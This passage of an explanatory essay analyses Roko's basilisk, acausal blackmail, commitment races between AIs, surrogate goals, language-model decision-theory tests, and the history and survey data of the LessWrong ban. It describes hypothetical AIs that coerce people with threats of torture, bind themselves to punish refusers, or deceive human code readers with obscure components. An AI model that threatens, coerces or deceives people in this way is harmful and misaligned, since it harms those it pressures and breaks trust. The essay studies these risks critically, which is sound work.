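which means that *k* must be above about 21%. Anna can be quite unsure of her own courage and still be a poor target. If punishing her loses the AI only 0.02, however, the threshold falls to about 5.2%. The threat then has to raise her chance of helping by only about 0.2 percentage points, and few people could be sure of holding out that firmly against torture they believed in.

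Before she is frightened, she can make it less likely that she will give in. She might put her savings where she can't quickly withdraw them, or promise a friend that she will never give money in response to an imagined threat. These are ordinary precommitments of the kind Schelling described, and they leave records that the AI could read.

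## 2019 to 2026: when both sides can commit

Anna's resolve protects her only if the AI takes it into account. If she can bind herself to refuse, the AI might also be able to bind itself to punish everyone who refuses, however firm they are.

Parfit described a conflict of this kind in *Reasons and Persons*. Two people share a desert island, and each can see exactly how the other is disposed to act. One becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, and enslaves the other by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. The slave then turns himself into a "threat-ignorer". The master can see this, so he stops making threats. Parfit remarks that the master was foolish not to have threatened in advance to ignore such a change. One day the master forgets what has happened and demands a coconut. The slave refuses, and the bomb kills them both.

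Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer but irrational for him to refuse the coconut. Schwarz and MacAskill later judged refusals in much the same way. But even the slave's freedom depended on his master noticing the change and responding to it.

### How many threateners respond?

Suppose that a share *r* of threateners is responsive and the rest are unresponsive. Each demands a price *C* and can inflict a harm *H*. A target whose policy is to pay loses *C* whichever kind she meets. If her policy is to refuse, the responsive threateners leave her alone and the unresponsive ones punish her, so she loses (1 − *r*) × *H* on average. Refusing is the better policy when

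(1 − *r*) × *H* < *C*.

With the figures from mechanical blackmail, a price of $1,000 and a harm of $1,000,000, refusing is better than paying only if more than 99.9% of threateners are responsive.

| Responsive share | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | $100 | $1,000 |
| 99.9% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 99% | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 90% | $100,000 | $1,000 |

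The threshold doesn't depend on how rare threateners are. If the target has only a 1% chance of ever meeting one, both average losses fall to a hundredth of their size and the threshold stays at 99.9%.

Fiona's blackmailer had to make mistakes less than 0.1% of the time, but that limit applies to mistakes and unresponsive threateners combined. If responsive threateners wrongly threaten a refuser with probability *e*, refusing is the better policy when *r* × *e* + (1 − *r*) is below *C*/*H*. If *e* is 0.05%, mistakes account for half of that limit, and only about one threatener in 2,000 can be unresponsive. Better prediction reduces mistakes, but it doesn't stop a threatener who knows she will refuse and punishes her anyway.

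The target might try to pay only the unresponsive threateners. If she can tell them apart and 99% are responsive, this policy costs her $10 on average. But once threateners learn of it, each has a reason to become unresponsive, and she ends up paying $1,000 every time. The share *r* therefore depends partly on how targets behave.

### Why become unresponsive?

This table gives the results for mechanical blackmail, with the threatener's payoff first. Publishing the information hurts both sides by $1,000,000.

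| | Target always pays | Target never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive threatener | $1,000, −$1,000 | $0, $0 |
| Unresponsive threatener | $1,000, −$1,000 | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 |

If the target's policy is already settled, the threatener gains nothing by being unresponsive and may lose a million dollars. He has a reason to become unresponsive only if doing so changes her policy. Taking his policy as fixed, she might pay because he will punish refusal regardless, but he might just as well take her policy as fixed and leave her alone because she will never pay.

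Suppose a share *s* of targets never pays, while the rest pay only unresponsive threateners. A threatener who becomes unresponsive gains $1,000 from each payer and pays to punish each refuser. If each punishment costs him $1,000,000, he profits only when *s* is below 0.1%, so a few refusers can deter him. If it costs him $100, he profits as long as *s* is below about 91%, so nearly everyone would have to refuse to deter him.

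He could do better still by sparing the refusers he recognizes, unless other targets find out. If ten of 1,000 targets never pay and each punishment costs him $100, sparing the ten saves him $1,000. But if two others who would each have paid $1,000 then refuse so that they will be spared too, he loses $2,000 and would have done better to punish all ten.

This reasoning doesn't easily apply to Anna's AI. She cannot observe whether it will make exceptions for firm refusers, so a policy of making none gives her no extra reason to help. The AI might still punish her if it had adopted a no-exceptions rule for another purpose, such as dealing with rival AIs, and the rule also covered her. That seems less likely than a policy aimed at her, though it would not require her to know anything about the AI.

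### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) explains why AIs might hurry into such rules. He uses "consequentialist" for an agent that chooses entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's past malice created its options. He calls consequentialists bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and give in themselves when a threat is credible and their reputation isn't at stake.

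Among such agents, whoever commits first has a large advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both throw out their wheels before looking, they crash. Each would be better off thinking longer before committing, but if she thinks too long, the other may commit first.

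Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it makes its choice, much more than on which acts earlier in time. An AI that won't exist for thirty years could in this sense commit before Anna, if she correctly worked out its commitment and only then decided what to do.

In one example in *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs resolve early on to punish bullies heavily, but they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up in an all-out war.

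A small case shows how reasonable agents could differ like this. Two AIs, A and B, can divide $10 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. A can use all of it, but B can use at most $6. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each of them $5 (5 × 5 = 25). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, so A gets $6.25 out of $10 and B gets $3.75 out of $6, or 62.5% each. If A asks for $6.25 and B follows Nash, B will think A is bullying it, even though A thinks its demand is fair.

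Kokotajlo recalled a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily, she couldn't make the commitment binding. An AI might be able to bind itself by changing its own code, and it might also be harder to retaliate against than a person. Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, but he thought the stakes justified much more work on them.

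#### Refusing to look

One reader pointed out, as Schelling had, that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it. A driver can counter the steering-wheel trick by wearing a blindfold, and if both drivers wear one, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo thought this problem mostly disappeared when agents learned about each other by reasoning. The reader replied that an agent could also choose not to simulate the other.

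*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, relied on a similar defense, in which each side avoids simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. He no longer thought that resisting acausal influence was easy, but he still thought his solution might keep a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster. Another proposal would make commitments binding only after a waiting period, during which each side could see what the others had done and withdraw. Its author acknowledged that this could start new races.

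Anna already can't see the AI's real policy, and even a draft of its code might not help her much. Soares, writing about bargains between people and a future AI, imagines an AI with a few obscure parts that its human readers can't follow. A more intelligent reader could see that the AI will keep its word only to those who understand these parts. The program looks trustworthy to the human readers, and the AI can cheat them without losing its better-informed partners. An AI could presumably fake a commitment to punish in the same way.

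### Making greed unprofitable

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents who, in some sense, "act like idiots" when someone appears to be committed. His example was the *ultimatum game*, in which two players divide $10 if they agree on a split and otherwise get nothing. If Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair and the other player insists on $6, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then averages slightly less than $5, so demanding $6 gains them nothing.

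More generally, if the fair share is *F* and someone demands a larger amount *x*, the rule is to accept with probability just below *F*/*x*.

| Demand | Chance of accepting, just below | Demander's average, just below | Responder's average, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always accepts | $5 exactly | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83.3% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $5 | $0.56 |

Someone who always accepts would get $4 when the other player demands $6, so the responder loses money on each greedy demand by following the rule, but this discourages people from making them. The rule also avoids the worst outcomes of a commitment race, because the responder doesn't set out to hurt anyone and refuses only often enough to make greedy demands unprofitable. For pure blackmail, where the threatener's fair share is zero, the rule means never paying.

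The two AIs need not agree exactly on what is fair. If B applies the rule to A's demand for $6.25, it accepts just under 80% of the time, so they lose about a fifth of their deals. This is wasteful but much better than war. Still, neither has a reason to think that its own view of fairness is the mistaken one, and a larger disagreement would waste more.

The rule also assumes that the demander adjusts to the responder. One critic imagined a player who first checks what his opponent considers fair, then punishes her for every dollar by which her idea differs from his. If she adjusted to him, she would adopt his idea of fairness. She follows Yudkowsky's rule because it gives the other player good incentives, but he could follow his own rule for the same reason. Yudkowsky answered that he would refuse to play a game that rewarded whoever reasoned one level higher, and that he expected other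 sufficiently intelligent agents to refuse too. The critic agreed that a superintelligence could do this but didn't see why most would, since refusing also reflects an idea of fairness.

Kokotajlo accepted that truly rational agents would probably handle these conflicts well. He worried that the AIs people actually build might get caught in a race while still immature. Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Neither Yudkowsky's arithmetic nor the replies to it establish how common unresponsive threateners would be.

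### What would have happened otherwise

Applying the rule requires knowing what share is fair, and refusing threats while accepting offers requires telling them apart. Both require a baseline. Nozick raised this problem with his example of the slave owner. If the baseline in the ultimatum game is no deal, a demand for $6 of the $10 is an offer, because accepting it leaves the responder $4 better off. If the baseline is an even split, the same demand is a threat to take away the $5 she would otherwise have had.

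Unresponsive threateners make the problem worse. Suppose a man burns down a shop every Thursday, and he tells a shopkeeper that he will skip hers for $1,000. One natural way to test whether this is a threat is to ask what he would do if he were certain that she would never pay. A responsive man would leave her alone, so he is making a threat, but an unresponsive man would burn down her shop anyway, so by this test he is offering to spare it. He can therefore turn his threat into an offer by making sure that a policy of refusing wouldn't prevent the fire.

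A better test might be what the man demanding money would do if *nobody* ever paid. A racketeer would then have no reason to burn anything, but an arsonist who loved fires would carry on. This test correctly identifies the racketeer's proposal as a threat, but it requires the shopkeeper to know why the man adopted his policy. By the same test, many strikes are threats too, since strikers lose wages and would have much less reason to walk out if no employer ever gave way. An employer who refused all threats could then never settle such a strike.

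In the discussion of his post, Kokotajlo suggested having an AI maximize expected value but reject any plan that fails a "would this constitute me being exploited?" test. An adversary could look for exploitative plans that pass the test, and a test strict enough to catch them all might also reject good bargains. Another participant objected that an opponent could adopt an equally rigid rule against compromise. The AI would then avoid exploitation but still suffer a great deal of harm.

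Without an agreed baseline, two agents can each sincerely promise never to make threats and still threaten each other. Roko's AI might even think that Anna owed it her help from the start, and so harmed it first by keeping her savings.

### Changing one's mind about a commitment

Someone who resolves early to refuse all threats may never have thought of unresponsive threateners. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, July 2023) uses a game of Chicken to study whether she should reconsider once she does. In the game, Alice faces a driver who predicts her perfectly and moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves after he dares, and −10 if they crash.

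A normal predictor swerves if he expects Alice to dare no matter what, so her best policy against him is always to dare. A "crazy" predictor dares whatever she is going to do. If *p* is her prior probability that he is crazy, always daring is worth −10*p* on average, while swerving whenever he dares is worth −1, so she should be willing to swerve if *p* is above 1/10. This is the same threshold as for the mixed population, with a loss of 1 from giving in and a harm of 10.

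Now suppose Alice first thinks of crazy predictors when she sees the other driver dare. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new idea and keeps daring, so she crashes if he is crazy. An *open-minded* one asks what prior she should have given the idea had she thought of it at the start, and swerves if that prior is above 1/10.

A normal predictor can take advantage of this. He knows that daring will make Alice think of crazy drivers, so he dares, and she swerves. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot in general be both safe from such manipulation and guaranteed to follow the policy that looks best from her revised prior. They prefer the guarantee, even though it sometimes lets others exploit her. Their result assumes that Alice has some acceptable way of choosing the revised prior, but they don't specify one.

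Blackmail has the same structure. Anna may have decided to refuse before she read about AIs that would punish her regardless of that decision. If she is open-minded, she would consider how much weight such AIs deserved from the start, and she might then decide to help. A threatener who expected this would have a reason to publicize the possibility of such AIs. Anna is protected because merely hearing about them doesn't oblige her to give them a high prior.

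*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong wiki entry that Demski edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in an agent's probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Demski had defended the approach in 2024 with a story in which Omega returns a week after the counterfactual mugging and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. A strict UDT agent still gives heads a probability of 50%, so her calculation gives the same result and she pays again. She could keep paying every week even though she knows the coin landed tails.

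#### How updateless would a superintelligence be?

In February 2024, Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on these questions, argued that updatelessness wouldn't automatically solve the bargaining problems of superintelligences. He mainly claimed that an agent has to trade the benefits of learning against those of commitment. If Alice lets her move depend on what the other driver does, she can avoid a crash, but she also gives him power over her. Even thinking hard about what he is likely to do can give him that power.

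Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would itself depend on what she had learned. FDT doesn't remove the problem either, because an FDT agent with a poor initial picture of her opponent can also rush into a bad commitment.

Soto thought there was less than a 50% chance that most superintelligences would converge on the same high level of updatelessness and coordinate without commitment races. Heavily updateless agents might do badly over time because they depend so much on their prior being right, but agents who keep learning might lose most of their resources to bullies. These arguments equally weaken Roko's assumption that a superintelligence would reason timelessly and the hope that every superintelligence would be impossible to blackmail. They are informal, however, and Soto's probability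 is a judgment.

### Reducing the damage

Since threats may sometimes go wrong whatever anyone does, some researchers have looked for ways to make them less harmful. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Caspar Oesterheld compared the danger to nuclear threats between countries and said similar conflicts could arise with AI making some of the decisions.

One idea is a *surrogate goal*. Suppose Fiona delegates her affairs to an AI and makes it care about a worthless token as much as it cares about her secret. The blackmailer may then threaten to destroy the token instead of publishing the secret. If the AI refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, Fiona loses only the token.

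Publishing the secret would have cost the blackmailer $1,000,000, so she needed a better than 99.9% chance that Fiona would pay. Destroying a token costs her almost nothing, so she could profit from threatening to do so even if Fiona's AI rarely paid, and Fiona would face many more demands than before. To prevent this, Fiona's AI must give in to a threat against the token only when it would have given in to the equivalent threat against the secret, and the blackmailer must believe that threatening the token will work just as well.

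Surrogate goals are an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off however the bargaining goes. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formally defined the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022) for games that people delegate to representatives whose instructions they can change.

Suppose two AIs claim a territory worth 10. If they fight, each wins half the time, but the war destroys 60% of the value, so each expects 0.5 × 4 = 2. They could agree to toss a coin for the intact territory whenever they would otherwise have fought, which gives each an expected 5. The agreement is safe only if both insist on the territory exactly as often as before. If an AI that used to back down now insists because it has less to lose from a coin toss than from a war, its rival's expected result falls from 10 to 5.

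Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that safe Pareto improvements exist in some games, given assumptions about how the representatives play. They also show that finding these improvements can be computationally hard. Their results don't require anyone to predict who will win the bargaining, but they don't show that threats will become rarer or that targets should refuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving advanced AI, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.

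None of this is much use to Anna. She can't make herself care about a token as much as she fears torture, and the AI could see that she didn't.

### Norms among many agents

Andrew Critch argued in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that people pay too much attention to bargains and threats between two distant agents. An agent that can reason about one distant mind can reason about many, and may care more about which norms such minds would generally accept. He expected these norms to resemble familiar ones, such as respecting other agents' boundaries. He also wrote that he knew of no dangerous idea about acausal trade that survived careful thought.

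Critch had proved theorems relevant to whether acausal trade is feasible, including results on how programs with limited computing power can cooperate by reasoning about each other's code. Those results extend earlier work by game theorists on proof-based cooperation. His claim that a large population of agents would settle on a norm against extortion rests on an informal argument about what many different minds would find acceptable, not on these theorems.

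Such a norm could deter an AI even if torturing Anna took almost no resources. If the AI would lose a millionth of its resources through other agents' disapproval of the torture, Anna's help would have to be worth more than that. One skeptic on LessWrong replied that superintelligences might extend their norms only to one another. People have norms against killing and eating each other, but most don't apply them to animals. Critch's argument helps Anna only if the norms protect those too weak to help enforce them.

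### How language models answer

Researchers can't yet test which decision theory a superintelligence would follow, but they can test language models. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), by Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues, contains two kinds of questions for this purpose. Some have an answer that all decision theorists would accept, and these measure how well a model understands the problems. Others ask what the model would choose in cases where the theories disagree.

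The models differed considerably in the theories they favored, but each model's attitudes were fairly consistent across types of question. Models that understood the problems better tended to give answers closer to EDT. If that trend continued, a more capable AI might be more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to cooperate with its twin.

This is only weak evidence for Roko's premise, since an EDT agent would not punish Anna once it knew she had refused. It would be more relevant to test whether a model pays Omega after the coin has landed tails, or carries out a threat after its target has refused, even though doing so leaves the model worse off. What a model writes about an imaginary case may also differ from what it does when it has something to lose. And the models in the 2024 study learned from human writing, including arguments about these problems, so their answers don't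 show what a superintelligence would conclude for itself.

AIs that learn from people could have a different weakness. One participant in the discussion of commitment races pointed out that humans often give in to threats, even empty ones, and feared that AIs might learn to do the same. Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. The other participant thought future threats could be much worse, because a threatener could demand that its victims build an AI that served it and then let that AI take over. That is close to what Roko imagined, and no government could stop a threatener that didn't exist yet.

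### Testing blackmail in small programs

In a LessWrong comment, Mitchell Porter suggested testing whether acausal blackmail makes sense by studying whether it can happen to a computer program. The programmer would write an agent that concludes that a distant agent is blackmailing it, then examine each step of its reasoning. The agent would need explicit grounds for believing that the blackmailer exists and for giving it enough weight to affect a decision. It is easy to skip these steps in a verbal argument.

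A first version could use the payoffs from mechanical blackmail. If each program runs the other, neither finishes, so the programmer has to add a time limit and decide what each agent does when time runs out. That decision could determine whether the blackmail succeeds, and the experiment might not show which choice is closer to a real encounter.

Kovařík and colleagues' model leaves out targets who read a threat and refuse anyway. They describe lifting that restriction as a worthwhile direction for future research.

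To represent Anna, the programmer would also have to hide most of the threatener's code from the target and let her guess what it says. He could then change the hidden part, see how often her guess changed with it, and measure how much of the code she needed to see before the threatener gained anything from a policy of punishing her.

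## 2010 to 2026: the ban, the publicity and the people who were frightened

Roko's argument can frighten people. Roko himself reported in 2010 that someone at the Singularity Institute had worried about a punishing AI "to the point of having terrible nightmares". That person couldn't dismiss the idea, but the nightmares aren't evidence that it is right, and neither is anything else people have felt about it since.

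### The deletion and the ban

*Roko's basilisk* reports that Yudkowsky deleted the post and all the discussion under it within four hours. His angry comment gave two reasons. The post might give people nightmares, and it might give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail against anyone who thought about them in enough detail. The notice he left behind relied on the first reason, saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and that this would justify removing it even if, as he hoped, everything in it was false.

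He also banned the topic. Moderators occasionally went through the forum removing comments about it, most of which argued against Roko, so readers who were already afraid had trouble finding reasons not to be. Some of them wrote to the editors of RationalWiki, almost the only site that discussed the idea, and the editors wrote their article partly in reply. In a section for frightened readers, they suggest spending time with people outside the forum and seeing a therapist if the anxiety persists.

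The ban also provoked an ordinary threat. In 2010, a user announced that for every censored post they saw, they would email right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting a harmful regulation passed, which would make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. Unlike Roko's AI, this user existed and had delivered the demand, but Yudkowsky did not give in.

Late that year, Carl Shulman, whose work Roko had garbled, said that reading the idea probably did most people more harm than good, because of a small chance of a large harm, though he called this estimate unstable. But he considered the deletion a mistake, because it had led more people to read about the idea, and he said that Yudkowsky knew this. Yudkowsky went on deleting comments anyway. Shulman offered to bet $500 against $50 that the forum would not ban another topic in the next 20 months, leaving aside cases such as spam and threats,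 a bet that makes sense only for someone more than 91% sure of winning.

### How the story spread

For some months, people called Roko's text "the Forbidden Post". A LessWrong user first used the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011, and it became a popular search term in late 2012.

By then RationalWiki had shaped how outsiders understood the affair. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph to its article on LessWrong that said Yudkowsky was protecting everyone from an idea too horrible to know. "Yes they really do believe that", the editor wrote. According to the Alignment Forum entry, the editor inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. LessWrong members could hardly correct it on their own forum, and RationalWiki remained the main source on the subject for several years.

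In July 2014, Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach claimed that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the premises, not that the AI was likely to exist. For those members, he wrote, this made the argument forbidden knowledge. He also quoted a friend who thought that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism". The Alignment Forum entry objects that writers who made such claims cited no evidence except the moderation.

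That November, the webcomic xkcd also referred to the basilisk. The comic's hidden caption, transcribed in explain xkcd's *1450*, is about a future AI that will torture anyone "who failed to make fun of the Roko's Basilisk people". In a LessWrong thread about the comic, *Todays xkcd*, one reader suggested a page saying what members actually thought, because RationalWiki's version dominated Google's results. LessWrong published such a page in October 2015, when it lifted the ban.

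The idea was now too well known to contain. In 2018, Elon Musk was about to post a pun about a "Rococo Basilisk" when he found that the musician Grimes had used it in a video three years earlier, and he contacted her. They began a relationship, and outlets including The Conversation explained the argument to readers interested in the couple.

### Belief or caution?

Critics took the ban as proof that Yudkowsky believed Roko. He gave a different explanation on Reddit in 2014. He had been shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would make future AIs torture people, promptly put it on the internet. He wrote that he had never thought Roko's own version was right, but that some variant might survive the obvious objections. He saw no reason to leave the post up, since reading about any of these variants would do nobody any good. He compared himself to the people in David Langford's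 story who try to clean the deadly picture off the walls.

Yudkowsky's 2010 comment partly supports this later account. He told readers to ignore all acausal blackmail and doubted that anyone knew enough to be a target, whereas someone convinced by Roko might have told them to donate. But he also called the idea a "genuinely dangerous thought" and said that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do extremely evil things, so he evidently took the general danger seriously at the time. He gave the milder account after four years of ridicule, which is a reason to give the 2010 comment more weight.

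The deletion alone doesn't show how likely the post seemed to be dangerous, because someone who sees no benefit in a post will delete it whether he puts the chance of danger at 50% or one in a million.

It is even weaker evidence about other members. Anyone with a few points from other users could post on LessWrong, and most of those who replied to Roko rejected his argument. Gwern Branwen, a prolific contributor, reported that "only a few" members seemed to take it very seriously, and said that the outsiders who described the victims so confidently didn't know any. But Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of the institute, wrote in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the idea seriously. *Roko's basilisk* also reports that some LessWrong posters tried to work out how to erase traces of themselves so that no AI could reconstruct them.

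### Was it an information hazard?

The Conversation defines an *information hazard* as a risk that comes from spreading true information. Instructions for making a weapon are a clear example. Roko's argument is an information hazard only if some version of it works, or if something true in it can hurt people in another way. A false argument can also cause distress, but the best response may be different. A good refutation calms people who fear a false threat, but if the threat could be real, publishing the refutation might help somebody repair the argument.

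In 2014, Yudkowsky explained with some reluctance why he thought the blackmail would fail. He added that experts on such hazards should normally never discuss them in public, even to say what is wrong with a proposal, and that he was keeping other objections to himself. His explanation was therefore not very reassuring to people who were already frightened.

His rule also left out the effects of the deletion. Suppose that 2,000 people would have read the post if he had left it up with the objections printed underneath, and that one in 100 of them, or 20 people, would have been frightened. If 100,000 people heard of the idea because of the deletion, and the same proportion were frightened, that would be 1,000 people. The real numbers are unknown, but deletion protects readers only if it reduces the number exposed to the idea, or at least the number exposed without the counterarguments.

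The Alignment Forum entry draws a similar lesson, citing a paper on information hazards which notes that the best response is often to behave as though there were no hazard. The entry also warns against generalizing from one peculiar case. The famous examples of censorship are mostly failures, because no one writes an article when a moderator quietly removes something and nobody notices.

Yudkowsky eventually called removing the post "a huge mistake", according to *Roko's basilisk*. In his 2014 account, he said he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko before deleting the post. He was admitting that he handled the post badly, which does not tell us whether any variant of the argument is dangerous.

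### How many people were frightened?

Roko is one of the few people whose reaction is on record. He left the forum after the deletion and removed all his posts and comments. When he returned briefly that December, he regretted following the link that had first led him to these subjects. He thought learning about them had made it possible for him to do himself great harm through a moment's inattention. His estimate of 1 in 500 was a guess, but it shows that he was at least partly serious.

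The only large set of figures comes from a survey of readers of LessWrong and related blogs in the spring of 2016. According to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016), it had 3,083 respondents, about half of whom answered the detailed questions on the basilisk. Of the respondents who said where they had read the argument, 323 named Roko's post and 314 named RationalWiki.

Of the 1,469 people who answered the survey question on whether the argument was correct, 75 (5.1%) said yes, 339 (23.1%) said it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 1,055 (71.8%) said no. Eight of the 75 had also said that they didn't know what the argument was. A few percent of survey respondents will agree to almost anything, so the number who really believed the argument may be smaller still.

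When asked whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk, 142 people (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. Another question asked for the longest time they had spent worrying:

| Longest time spent worrying | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds or a minute | 535 | 35.2% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% |
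| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week to a month | 17 | 1.1% |
| More than a month | 8 | 0.5% |

Only 331 people reported any anxiety, but 804 said how long they had worried, so many must have counted a moment's thought as worry. Of those 804, 711 had worried for an hour at most. At the time of the survey, 29 people were worried, and another 60 were worried but said they worried about everything.

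These figures come from volunteers, and people badly frightened by the idea may have stayed away from LessWrong or skipped the questions. Some respondents may have lied for fun. The survey can't show how common serious distress was among everyone who heard the argument, but it suggests that most readers who felt any distress got over it quickly, while a small number did not.

It also partly answers the "referendum on autism". Autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but the difference was much larger for people with anxiety disorders, especially those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. This fits the emails from readers who knew the argument was silly but could not stop thinking about it.

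About half of the respondents saw no danger in thought experiments like Roko's. Those who did mostly worried about social dangers. The most common worry, chosen by 253 people, was that such ideas "make everybody involved look foolish". Only 199 mentioned decision theory, and 136 of those also mentioned social reasons.

### A religious pattern

Beth Singler's 2018 study, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, treats the episode as *implicit religion*, commitments that take a religious form among people who may not call them religious. She considers how the argument draws on older religious ones, how the community reacted, and why people expect the Singularity to be a being with its own purposes. She finds this significant because AI research has a secular reputation and because the community openly contrasted its pursuit of rationality with religion.

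The resemblance to religion may help explain why the idea spread. A powerful judge, a punishment after death and a special danger for those who have heard the message were all familiar before anyone wrote about decision theory. But an argument can resemble a religious one and still be valid, so refuting Roko's argument requires showing what is wrong with its premises.

In 2025, the New York Times reported on a more extreme case, that of Ziz LaSota, a blogger whose associates became known as the Zizians. LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk. She wrote that if she kept trying to save the world, she expected all the unfriendly AIs to band together and torture her "until the end of the universe".

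She feared an AI that would punish her for trying to save the world, whereas Roko's AI punishes people who do too little to save it.

Prosecutors have accused several people associated with LaSota of involvement in killings. Her blog shows that she feared future AIs, but not that this fear led to anyone's death. When Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, discussed the group, she pointed to the much broader belief that AI will either solve every problem or kill everybody. She thought this belief was already partway to a doomsday cult.

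### Belief as an ordinary cause

An AI that nobody has built can clearly influence people in one way, through what they believe about it. If somebody writes a post about such an AI and Anna believes it, she might give away $500 or lose a night's sleep. These are ordinary causes and effects, and the AI takes part in none of them.

She would lose her $500 even if nobody ever built the AI, so the writer, not the AI, influenced her. *Roko's basilisk* compares the threat to a voodoo doll, which can hurt only people who believe in it.

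Anyone who spread the fear to collect money from frightened people would be deceiving them or making a threat of their own. Critics suspected the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of profiting in this way, although Roko had written his argument *against* its plans. In the 2016 survey, people who thought the argument correct and people who had merely worried about it were each about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI. But the believers gave $6,601, around 5% of the total, and they also made up around 5% of the respondents. The most common gift among the worriers was $10, a surprisingly small sum for anyone who expected to be tortured for giving less than they could.

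The survey can't show whether the fear caused any of these gifts. People who worry about AI in general are more likely both to donate to MIRI and to take an interest in the basilisk. A few false answers about large donations could also have changed the totals.

Besides raising money, belief could lead engineers to build a punishing AI because they feared that somebody else would, as in the example of the ten laboratories. In a 2018 episode of the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, an engineer gives a similar reason for working on an AI. A real AI built for this reason might punish people, but it would exist because of present fears, without any influence from the future.

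In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko compares the AI industry's alarmism to Roko's basilisk. Two Anthropic engineers had written that AI could kill everyone, and one of them put the chance at over 10% within ten years. Burneko asks why people who believe this mostly keep working on AI, though he notes that one of the two, Jacob Coxon, had quit. He thinks the industry's alarmists want the public to accept AI as inevitable and argue about how to build it rather than whether to. He calls this the basilisk's "basic trick", because both treat the future as fixed and leave out people's ability to decide against it.

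He offers no direct evidence about the engineers' motives, and the comparison fits only part of Roko's argument. An AI that killed everyone would kill its helpers too, so *p* and *q* in Anna's calculation would be equal and the danger would give her no reason to help. The engineers were warning of a harm that nobody could avoid by complying.

The comparison works better for the first of Roko's premises, that such an AI will exist. An engineer who is sure that a competitor will build a dangerous system anyway may see little point in refusing to build one. If enough engineers think so, their belief helps bring the system about, even if the system has no goal of punishing those who refused.
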